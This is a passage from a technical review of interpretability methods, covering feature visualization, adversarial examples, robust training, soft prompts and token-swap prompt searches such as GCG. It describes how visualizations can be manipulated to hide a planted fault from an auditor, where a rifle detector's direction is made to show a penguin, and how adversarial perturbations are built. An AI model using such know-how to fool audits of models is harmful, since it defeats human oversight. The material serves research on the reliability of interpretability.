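Bareeva and colleagues also show how this manipulation could hide a serious fault. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with the wrong label for assault rifles, so it classified them all as harmless. Visualizing the internal direction for assault rifles would normally show a rifle, and an auditor could then find that this direction pushes the detector towards "no weapon". After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin, even though the direction still responded to rifles and the detector still missed them all.

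To manipulate a visualization, someone must know roughly where the search will start and which coordinates it will use. A search that stays outside the altered region should be unaffected, but trying a few different settings may not be enough to avoid that region. The manipulation worked when the search used random transformations and when it used Adam, and Bareeva and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it also works against MACO.

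They recommend checking the photographs that activate the unit most. About 91 of the top 100 stayed the same after manipulation for the rifle direction, and about 72 for the spider unit. No penguins appeared among the top photographs for the rifle direction, but a Dalmatian ranked first for the spider unit. This check works because the fine-tuning was designed to preserve responses to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have manipulated the top photographs instead, so agreement between the visualization and the top photographs is reassuring but not conclusive.

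### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The manipulated networks are special cases, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general result. Suppose that somebody knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and knows both values. For any other image, they could simply guess the midpoint, and this guess would never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

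The theorem is that, for most kinds of function, no other rule for using this information can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, there is another unit of the same kind, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some input.

The proof needs only two units, each a function of a single number from 0 to 1. Both have their lowest activation, 0, at input 0 and their highest, 1, at input 1. The first unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make the highest and lowest points unique and still leave the two activations at 0.5 almost 1 apart.

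The table shows how much someone must already know about the unit for its highest and lowest points to be informative. The second column covers both exact predictions and predictions to any desired accuracy.

| What is known about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
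| It is part of a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its activation changes by at most L per unit of distance | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
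| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the proven limit is weaker, since it rules out only a guaranteed error below a quarter of the range.

The "no" for linear units with several inputs may be surprising. The two-pixel unit from earlier, a = x₁ − 0.8x₂, shows how it comes about. With brightness between 0 and 1, its activation is highest at (1, 0) and lowest at (0, 1). Two quite different linear units match it at both points:

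| Unit | Activation at (1, 0) | Activation at (0, 1) | Activation at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.8x₁ − 0.8, which ignores the second pixel | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 − 1.8x₂, which ignores the first pixel | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

An all-white image puts one of these units at its maximum and another at its minimum. The visualization (1, 0) is correct for all three units, so it cannot show which pixel matters.

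In this case, changing the feasible set gives the units different visualizations. Suppose the search may return only images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from mid-grey, a disc that fits inside the square. The best image for a linear unit then lies in the direction of its weights from mid-grey, at (0.89, 0.19) for the first unit, (1, 0.5) for the second and (0.5, 0) for the third. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that removing the pixel limits or adding a regularizer can make linear units easier to recover.

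This remedy works only because we know the unit is linear. If the unit could be any function, restricting the search to a subset, such as a dataset or the images a generator can produce, does not help. Two functions can share their highest and lowest points within the subset and differ everywhere else in it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a handful of top images does not help much either, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten local maxima and still behave differently near them.

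The theorem limits only what a researcher can learn from the extreme images alone. If the researcher also records the unit's activations for many varied images, including images that activate it weakly or moderately, each measurement rules out some of the functions that fit the visualization. To predict the response to a new image from these measurements, the researcher still needs some reason to expect similar images to give similar activations. A researcher who has the weights can instead run the network on the new image and read off the activation.

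The result from Geirhos and colleagues is also a worst-case one, so it is compatible with people doing better than chance, as they did in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, where their expectations happened to suit the units they saw. Geirhos and colleagues argue that for every unit someone reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualization that they would misread, and that no known method tells the two apart in advance. How often training produces units that people would misread is an open question. The human studies suggest that people don't usually misread units when the photographs activate them strongly, but give little reason to expect the same for more ordinary photographs.

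The theorem suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which the 2023 study had measured people's accuracy. They started searches from the photographs that activated each unit most and measured how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. People were more accurate on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (the correlation between angle and accuracy was −0.36). But the correlation between accuracy and how far the whole path strayed from a straight line was only 0.02, so the evidence that simplicity helps is preliminary.

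## How does the permitted change decide what an adversarial example shows?

Ideally, a search for adversarial examples would allow all the changes that don't affect how a person judges the image, and only those. Nobody can write that set down, so researchers use sets that a computer can check. Most of these sets limit the change to each pixel or the total squared change. Others limit the number of altered pixels, allow small shifts or changes of colour, or let the search alter the latent code of an image generator.

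These limits can lead to different perturbations even for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier sees four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and computes the score

z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

The search starts from a mid-grey image and tries to raise z.

| Permitted change | Best change to the four pixels | Rise in z |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80 |
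| Squared changes that sum to at most 0.04 | (0.17, −0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.94 |
| One pixel by any amount | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 2.00 |
| The brightness of the whole image by at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.40 |

As with the two-pixel unit earlier, the squared limit gives a perturbation proportional to the weights, while the per-pixel limit gives one that reflects only their signs, so all four pixels look equally important. The one-pixel search finds only the largest weight, and the brightness search depends only on the sum of the weights.

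With a per-pixel limit, z rises by the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a photograph of 150,000 numbers, many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large change in z, even if no single weight is large.

Even a small shift can far exceed a limit on changes to pixel values. If only the second pixel is bright, z is −2, and moving the bright pixel one place to the left raises z to 4. A person would hardly notice a one-pixel shift in a large photograph, but here the squared change is 2, fifty times the limit in the table.

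Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues build the permitted set into their definition of a feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the most harmful permitted change δ to each image:

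E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Whether a feature passes can depend on the limit. For example, suppose f = z − 2 and the average of y·f(x) is 0.9. If no pixel reaches the end of its range, the worst change under the per-pixel limit lowers the average to 0.10, so the feature is robust under that limit. The worst change under the squared limit lowers the average to −0.04, which makes the feature non-robust.

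### Training on perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain features that also occur in real photographs. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then altered every training image:

1. They chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
2. They searched for an image within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original that the network would assign to the target class. They used projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and moves back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step goes too far.
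3. They labelled the altered image with the target class.

The new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on such sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
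|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks did much better, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify the target class in real photographs.

Some of the accuracy with random targets comes from robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but a perturbation that moves it by 0.1 towards the target makes it slightly correlated with the new label, and a new network can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that such leaks can account for an accuracy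 of at least 23.5 per cent, out of a total of 88 per cent. Leakage cannot explain the accuracy with fixed targets, because the robust features still match the original class, so learning from them would push the network towards the wrong answer at test time.

Another experiment removed features instead of adding them. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until its activations matched the original's in the second-to-last layer of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had an accuracy of 85.4 per cent, which fell to 21.9 per cent under attack at a distance of 0.5. A network trained in the same way on the original photographs had an accuracy of 0 per cent under that attack.

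As a control, Ilyas and colleagues matched the activations of an ordinary network. A new network trained on the resulting images had 87.7 per cent accuracy on clean photographs and 0 per cent under attack. When the search started from noise, clean accuracy was only 45.6 per cent, so the starting point affected how much a new network could learn even in the control. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the images made from noise were too unlike real photographs.

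### Perturbations that do not teach the target class

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, kept the permitted set fixed and changed the objective. Standard projected gradient descent lowers the loss L(f, x, t), which is small when the network f assigns image x to the target class t. Nakkiran instead minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The search therefore looks for an image that fools f while the other ten still classify it correctly. If a pattern is evidence for the target class in all the networks, adding it raises the second term.

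Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with each class relabelled as the next. In the table, "true" accuracy is the share of ordinary test photographs that the newly trained network classified correctly, and "shifted" accuracy is the share it assigned to the next class.

| Limit and search | Fools f | Fools a new network | True accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
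| 8/255 per pixel, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per pixel, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean distance 2.5, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean distance 2.5, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both searches nearly always fool f, but only the standard one produces images from which a new network learns to recognize the target class. A new network trained on Nakkiran's images learns to assign the shifted label to the visible content. Both searches attack the same network and use the same permitted set, so the difference must come from the objective. A successful attack therefore doesn't show whether f relies on a pattern that generalizes or has a quirk of its own.

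Nakkiran's objective also biases the result. Its second term rewards perturbations that strengthen the evidence for the true class, which makes the shifted labels easier to learn. Features of the target class might still be present but too weak to matter beside this evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's perturbations supported their view, because these perturbations neither transfer to other networks nor teach the target class. In their own experiments, the original perturbations most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the relabelled images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

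Nakkiran also built a dataset in which such bugs arise from overfitting. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it had learned even the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to alter its answer for almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

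### Perturbations at different frequencies

An unrestricted search on an ordinary network usually returns fine-grained noise, as unregularized feature visualization does. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested, without an optimizer, whether such networks are vulnerable only at high frequencies. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, always with the same total strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency.

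An ordinary network made many errors when the added noise was at any but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise or adversarial examples greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When the noise contained only very low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks.

High frequencies can be useful for classification. Yin and colleagues removed almost everything except the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on these filtered images. It classified about half of them correctly, although a person could see almost nothing in them.

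Yin and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for perturbations. The perturbations it found for the ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, whereas photographs are concentrated in the low ones. Those for the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. They warn that such statistics depend on how the adversary constructs the perturbation. They expected a search confined to low frequencies to find errors easily, which would make removing high frequencies, as JPEG compression does, a poor defence.

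Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) had already run such a search on ImageNet photographs in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves and let the optimizer adjust only the lowest frequencies in each direction.

| Frequencies available in each direction | Numbers to adjust | Mean squared change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
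| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

The search still succeeded every time with only 1/64 of the original numbers, but the squared change was 2.5 times as large. The perturbations became visibly smoother as the range of frequencies shrank. So the finding that a tiny change can make this network misclassify a photograph doesn't depend on the search, but the noisy look of the usual perturbations does.

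*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compares searches that keep only low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, which separates the effect of the search space's size from the effect of the frequencies it contains. According to Guo and colleagues, the paper concludes that the advantage of low frequencies does not come merely from having fewer numbers to adjust, since high frequencies alone do not give the same benefit.

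Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, find that which frequencies a network is most sensitive to depends on its dataset, training method and architecture. But sensitivity to individual frequencies leaves out a great deal. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Its accuracy on pictures with the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent, although it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

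### Moving the prior into the model

Adversarial training uses the permitted set while the network is learning. For each training image, an inner search finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the changed image. The weights θ minimise

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where the maximum is over the permitted changes δ.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 in this way with a Euclidean limit of 3. They visualized units in the layer before the output by gradient ascent on pixels, without a regularizer. For an ordinary network, the resulting images often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. For the robust network, the images for a given unit showed the same recognizable concept whatever the starting image, even when it was noise.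 The test photographs that activated the unit most also showed this concept.

Ilyas and colleagues work out why training has this effect in a simple case, where two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means. Consider two independent measurements of an image:

| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the two classes | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.01 |
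| Weight after ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Weight after adversarial training | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both measurements separate the classes equally well, since the means are two standard deviations apart in each. But a change of 0.1 is enough to cancel the second. Ordinary training gives each measurement a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit does the same after replacing each variance v by

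v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4)

where c grows with the size of the permitted change. The table uses c = 0.1. Gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier changes the second measurement ten times as fast as the first, although the classes differ far more in the first. On the robust classifier, it changes both at similar rates.

Yin and colleagues suggest that robust networks may have meaningful gradients because those gradients are biased toward low frequencies, much like a feature visualization search over scaled frequencies. If so, the network now has the bias that researchers used to build into the search.

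Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images involve no additional bias, unlike regularized visualizations. This is true of the search, but the limit used in training changed the network itself. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13 per cent for the standard network to 57.90 per cent for the robust one, and on Restricted ImageNet from 98.01 to 92.39 per cent.

A clear picture from the robust network is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary one, which may get some of its extra accuracy from the features that adversarial training suppresses. A researcher also cannot look up the corresponding unit in the ordinary network, because two separately trained networks may not have matching units in their inner layers. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

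### Changing features instead of pixels

Permitting visible changes to the image can also produce recognizable adversarial examples, without changing the network. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjust the internal activations of BigGAN to produce a patch, which they paste over a sixteenth of a photograph. They look for a single patch that makes a ResNet-50 assign many photographs to a chosen wrong class, wherever they paste it and under random transformations.

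One attack was designed to make the network classify bees as flies. A search over pixels returned a patch of high-frequency patterns without coherent objects, while the search through BigGAN returned coloured balls. This suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. To test this with a natural object, Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55 per cent confidence and the edited one as a fly with 97 per cent confidence.

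The traffic light did not come from BigGAN, so this result doesn't depend on the generator's prior, though it does depend on some selection. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the target confidence rose most. The test shows that the association exists but doesn't measure how often it would cause errors. The result also applies to particular source images, since the patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies.

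Casper and colleagues also compared seven kinds of patch, using only patches that the network did not assign to the target class when it classified them alone. Patches from a plain pixel search were the least effective. A pixel search can in principle return any patch that BigGAN can draw, but having more possible patches did not help it find better ones. For comparison, shrunken photographs of the target class produced an average confidence of only 0.0024 when used as patches.

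The ten best BigGAN patches still worked to some extent when printed and photographed next to real objects, with an average confidence of 0.31. Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept and propose a stricter test, in which people use such tools to find flaws planted in a network.

### Images that look different but have the same representation

One can also search for the opposite, an image that looks different to a person but produces the same activations in the network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such images model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They start from white noise and adjust it until its activations at one stage of the network match those of a photograph. They don't limit how much the image's pixels can differ from the photograph's.

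An image counted as a metamer only if its activations matched the original photograph's far more closely than those of randomly paired photographs matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten vision networks, people recognized fewer of the metamers from later stages, and did little better than chance on those from the latest stages. The networks recognized these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Changing the optimization method altered how the metamers looked, but people still recognized them poorly.

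The starting point can determine what such an image resembles. When Engstrom and colleagues ran a similar search on an ordinary network from a second photograph, the result usually still looked like that second photograph. The original photograph also matches its own activations exactly. A noisy metamer therefore shows that the network treats some unrecognizable images like the photograph, but not that every image it treats this way must look like noise.

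When Engstrom and colleagues tried this on their robust network, they had to change the starting photograph greatly to match the target's activations, and the result resembled the target. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to training or architecture also made metamers easier to recognize, though never as easy as natural images. But a network's resistance to adversarial examples did not fully predict how recognizable its metamers were. Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers that people could not recognize, so many of the invariances seem to be specific to one network.

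### Interference between features

Recent work looks for a cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other features and measures interference. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An adversary can activate many features slightly, in a combination that makes their effects add up.

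Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in a small linear network. The input contains evidence for k classes, which an encoder W squeezes into m dimensions. A row of output weights, w_c, then gives the score for each class c. Under a Euclidean limit, the change that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to

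Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Perturbations from projected gradient descent closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form and its right-hand side is the gradient the search follows.

A comparison with networks that had as many dimensions as classes is more informative. In 1,000 attempts, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples for these networks, because any input that changed the prediction also changed the true class. The arrangement of the features also affected whether attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starts. Only 5 per cent transferred when the features in the data were independent and the networks arranged them differently, compared with 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on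 every network.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how strongly each attack affected the classes not involved in it, and compared this with the effect predicted from the overlap of the output weights. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between the output classes cannot be the only reason they work. They say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

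Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Among toy models storing up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The paper also suggests that the perturbations in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment can teach a new network because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

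Gorton and Lewis could change the robustness of a real image classifier, ResNet18, but could not directly change its superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, and they took this as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct, even if there is no less interference. In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of directions in use from 29 to 6. Interference then predicted the attacks better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79.

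## What do searches over soft prompts and real text find?

Gradient ascent works by changing numbers slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Researchers searching for a prompt can optimize embeddings directly, which gives a soft prompt that may not match any text a person could type. They can also keep to real tokens and swap them one at a time, though the resulting prompt may be something nobody would write.

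A soft prompt of length k consists of k vectors with d adjustable entries each, while a text prompt of the same length consists of k tokens chosen from a fixed vocabulary. In the large version of GPT-2, d is 1,280 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A soft prompt of length 14 therefore has 17,920 adjustable numbers, while there are about 10⁶⁶ possible texts of that length. Each text is a single point in the space of soft prompts, and the optimizer can also stop anywhere between these points. The best soft prompt must therefore do at least as well as the best text, but it doesn't come with an interpretation as text.

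Researchers usually train a soft prompt for a task by putting it in front of each input and adjusting its vectors to reduce errors on labelled examples, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

### Reading the nearest tokens

An obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this reading can be from what the prompt does. They chose an arbitrary text t and minimised

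ℓ(p) + γ‖p − e(t)‖²/k

where ℓ(p) is the loss on the task with soft prompt p, e(t) contains the embeddings of the text, and γ sets how strongly the text pulls the vectors towards it.

They used 62 texts: 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile. The model was GPT-2 large. The tasks were to grade the sentiment of film reviews on two levels (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sort news by topic (AGNews), tell subjective sentences from objective ones (Subj), and identify the kind of answer a question asks for (TREC). For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length from the same starting points with γ = 0. With γ = 0.01, the averages were:

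| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap of nearest tokens with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The pull reduced accuracy by at most 2.0 per cent of its original value on four of the tasks and 2.3 per cent on TREC. One soft prompt graded film reviews about as well as any other, but it read, token for token, as a C++ function that keeps a number within a range.

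The effect was stronger in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2 per cent for the largest (1.5 billion). Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with only four vectors the overlap stayed below 60 per cent.

Khashabi and colleagues also pulled the soft prompts towards accurate descriptions of their tasks. This lowered accuracy by 1.6 per cent on average, about as much as pulling them towards irrelevant text, so being near a correct description gave no advantage.

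Their explanation is that each token is the nearest one to every vector in a region of embedding space, and later layers can respond very differently to different vectors in that region. A shift too small to change which token is nearest can still change what the model does, much as a small perturbation can change how a network classifies a photograph.

Which token is "nearest" also depends on the measure. Khashabi and colleagues used Euclidean distance for the pull but decoded each soft vector as the token with the largest dot product, which favours tokens with long embeddings. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0) and token B has (3, 1). A soft vector at (1, 0) coincides with A, but its dot product is 3 with B and only 1 with A, so it is decoded as B.

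These prompts are misleading by design, and ordinary training might give more informative ones. The readings sometimes contained a trace of the task. In one SST-5 run, a sentence about "passive sheep" became one about "terrible sheep" in the reading, and "terrible" is one of the five grades. But another reading contained "GoPro", and someone who didn't know the task could not have told which word mattered.

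Ordinary training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained a soft prompt of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, find objects in specialised pictures. The text tokens nearest to these vectors stayed close to the ones the search started from, so they mostly reveal the starting point. But when the text left out the object's name, the nearest image patches showed the object. The soft prompt contained something recognizable that a reader limited to the text vocabulary would have missed.

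*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes that a text is a faithful reading of a soft prompt if its embeddings are close to the soft prompt or if it works about as well on the task. The disguised prompts meet the first criterion, but a C++ function is unlikely to work as an instruction to grade film reviews, so performance is the more useful criterion. The paper also argues that a search needs an explicit incentive to produce readable prompts. Khashabi and colleagues warn that even rewarding both usefulness and readability could produce a soft prompt that works but has a readable, irrelevant interpretation.

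### Asking a model for a description

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that has the model describe a soft prompt. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and records the activations at one layer. It then runs the model on a text that describes several other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens, replacing the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones. The model continues the text, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

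For two Llama models, the best descriptions named all of a task's class labels, and descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate. These results exclude TREC, where accuracy and descriptions were both poor.

A more informative test used SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words tend to go with certain answers. Ramati and colleagues asked for a description of the features the soft prompt used. When the description contained a word associated with an answer, the model tended to give that answer too often, but when it contained no such words, this bias was close to zero on average. So the descriptions predicted a flaw in the model's behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the task alone.

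InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which layer supplies the activations and which layer receives them. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 such pairs, and most produce nonsense. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, instead trained a copy of this model to translate soft prompts into text, using pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions. They compared it with InSPEcT on tasks that the translator had not seen:

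| Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels named correctly, classification tasks | 80% | 0% |
| Descriptions that work at least as well as a generic prompt, varied tasks | 84% | 47% |
| Share of the soft prompt's score that the description retains, varied tasks | 32% | 13% |

The translator did better than the 32 per cent suggests. Its descriptions scored 0.22 and the soft prompts about 0.7, but the original task instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Any plain description of the task would therefore probably leave most of the gap. A soft prompt may do more than describe the task, such as fix the exact form of the answers.

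The translator's descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong. For a soft prompt trained on SST-5, it described the task as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For Subj, it named both labels correctly but wrongly added that the texts were reviews of food products on Amazon. The translator has learned what instructions usually look like and can fill in missing details. Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that their training data described each task but not how to solve it.

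*Your Model Already Knows* includes a control for this problem. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects it was detecting, and the researchers condensed these descriptions into a written instruction. On a detection scale from 0 to 100, this instruction scored 12.5, compared with 10.8 for the class names alone. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so most of the improvement came from asking for descriptions. The remaining 0.3 is too small to attribute confidently to the soft prompt.

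### Swapping one token at a time

Searches over real text avoid the problem of translation, but they have far more candidates than they can test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token in a prompt of 12. The gradient helps to choose among them. If eᵢ is the embedding of the current token and eⱼ that of a possible replacement, the predicted change in the objective f is

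Δf ≈ (eⱼ − eᵢ) · ∂f/∂e

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position. The search then picks some of the highest-ranked swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the best. This method is called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.

The estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Among the highest-ranked swaps, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those further down, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The method also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG might therefore find it harder to identify a feature that responds to punctuation, even though every punctuation mark is in the feasible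 set.

### A curve of prompts

Without any penalty, token swaps usually produce gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a fluency penalty and maximised

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation on text t and H(t) is the mean cross-entropy. To compute H, a language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the search averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Predictable text has a low H. As with penalties on images, this one acts as a prior, supplied here by a language model.

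No single λ suits every unit, so their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), uses several at once:

1. It keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. It makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping single tokens, using the gradient to choose them.
3. From all 256 variants, it keeps the best one for each λ.

It repeats the last two steps 300 times. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local maxima. The resulting prompts form a curve from fluent text to text that strongly activates the unit.

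One such curve, for a neuron in layer 17 of the language model Pythia-12B, includes these prompts:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 30 |
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 2.10 | 49 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 94 |
| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.54 | 3,596 |

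Perplexity is the exponential of H. A typical 12-token piece of the Pile has a perplexity of about 40, and 121 is one standard deviation above the mean on the logarithmic scale.

The most fluent prompt hardly activates the neuron. The middle two suggest that the neuron detects advertisements for entertainment, while the last reads more like a list of American television networks. Television is common to all four, but the advertising disappears as the penalty weakens. A researcher who published only the third prompt could easily have described the neuron as an advertisement detector. However, prompts along a curve can be derived from one another by single swaps, so a word that appears in several of them may just be left over from an earlier prompt.

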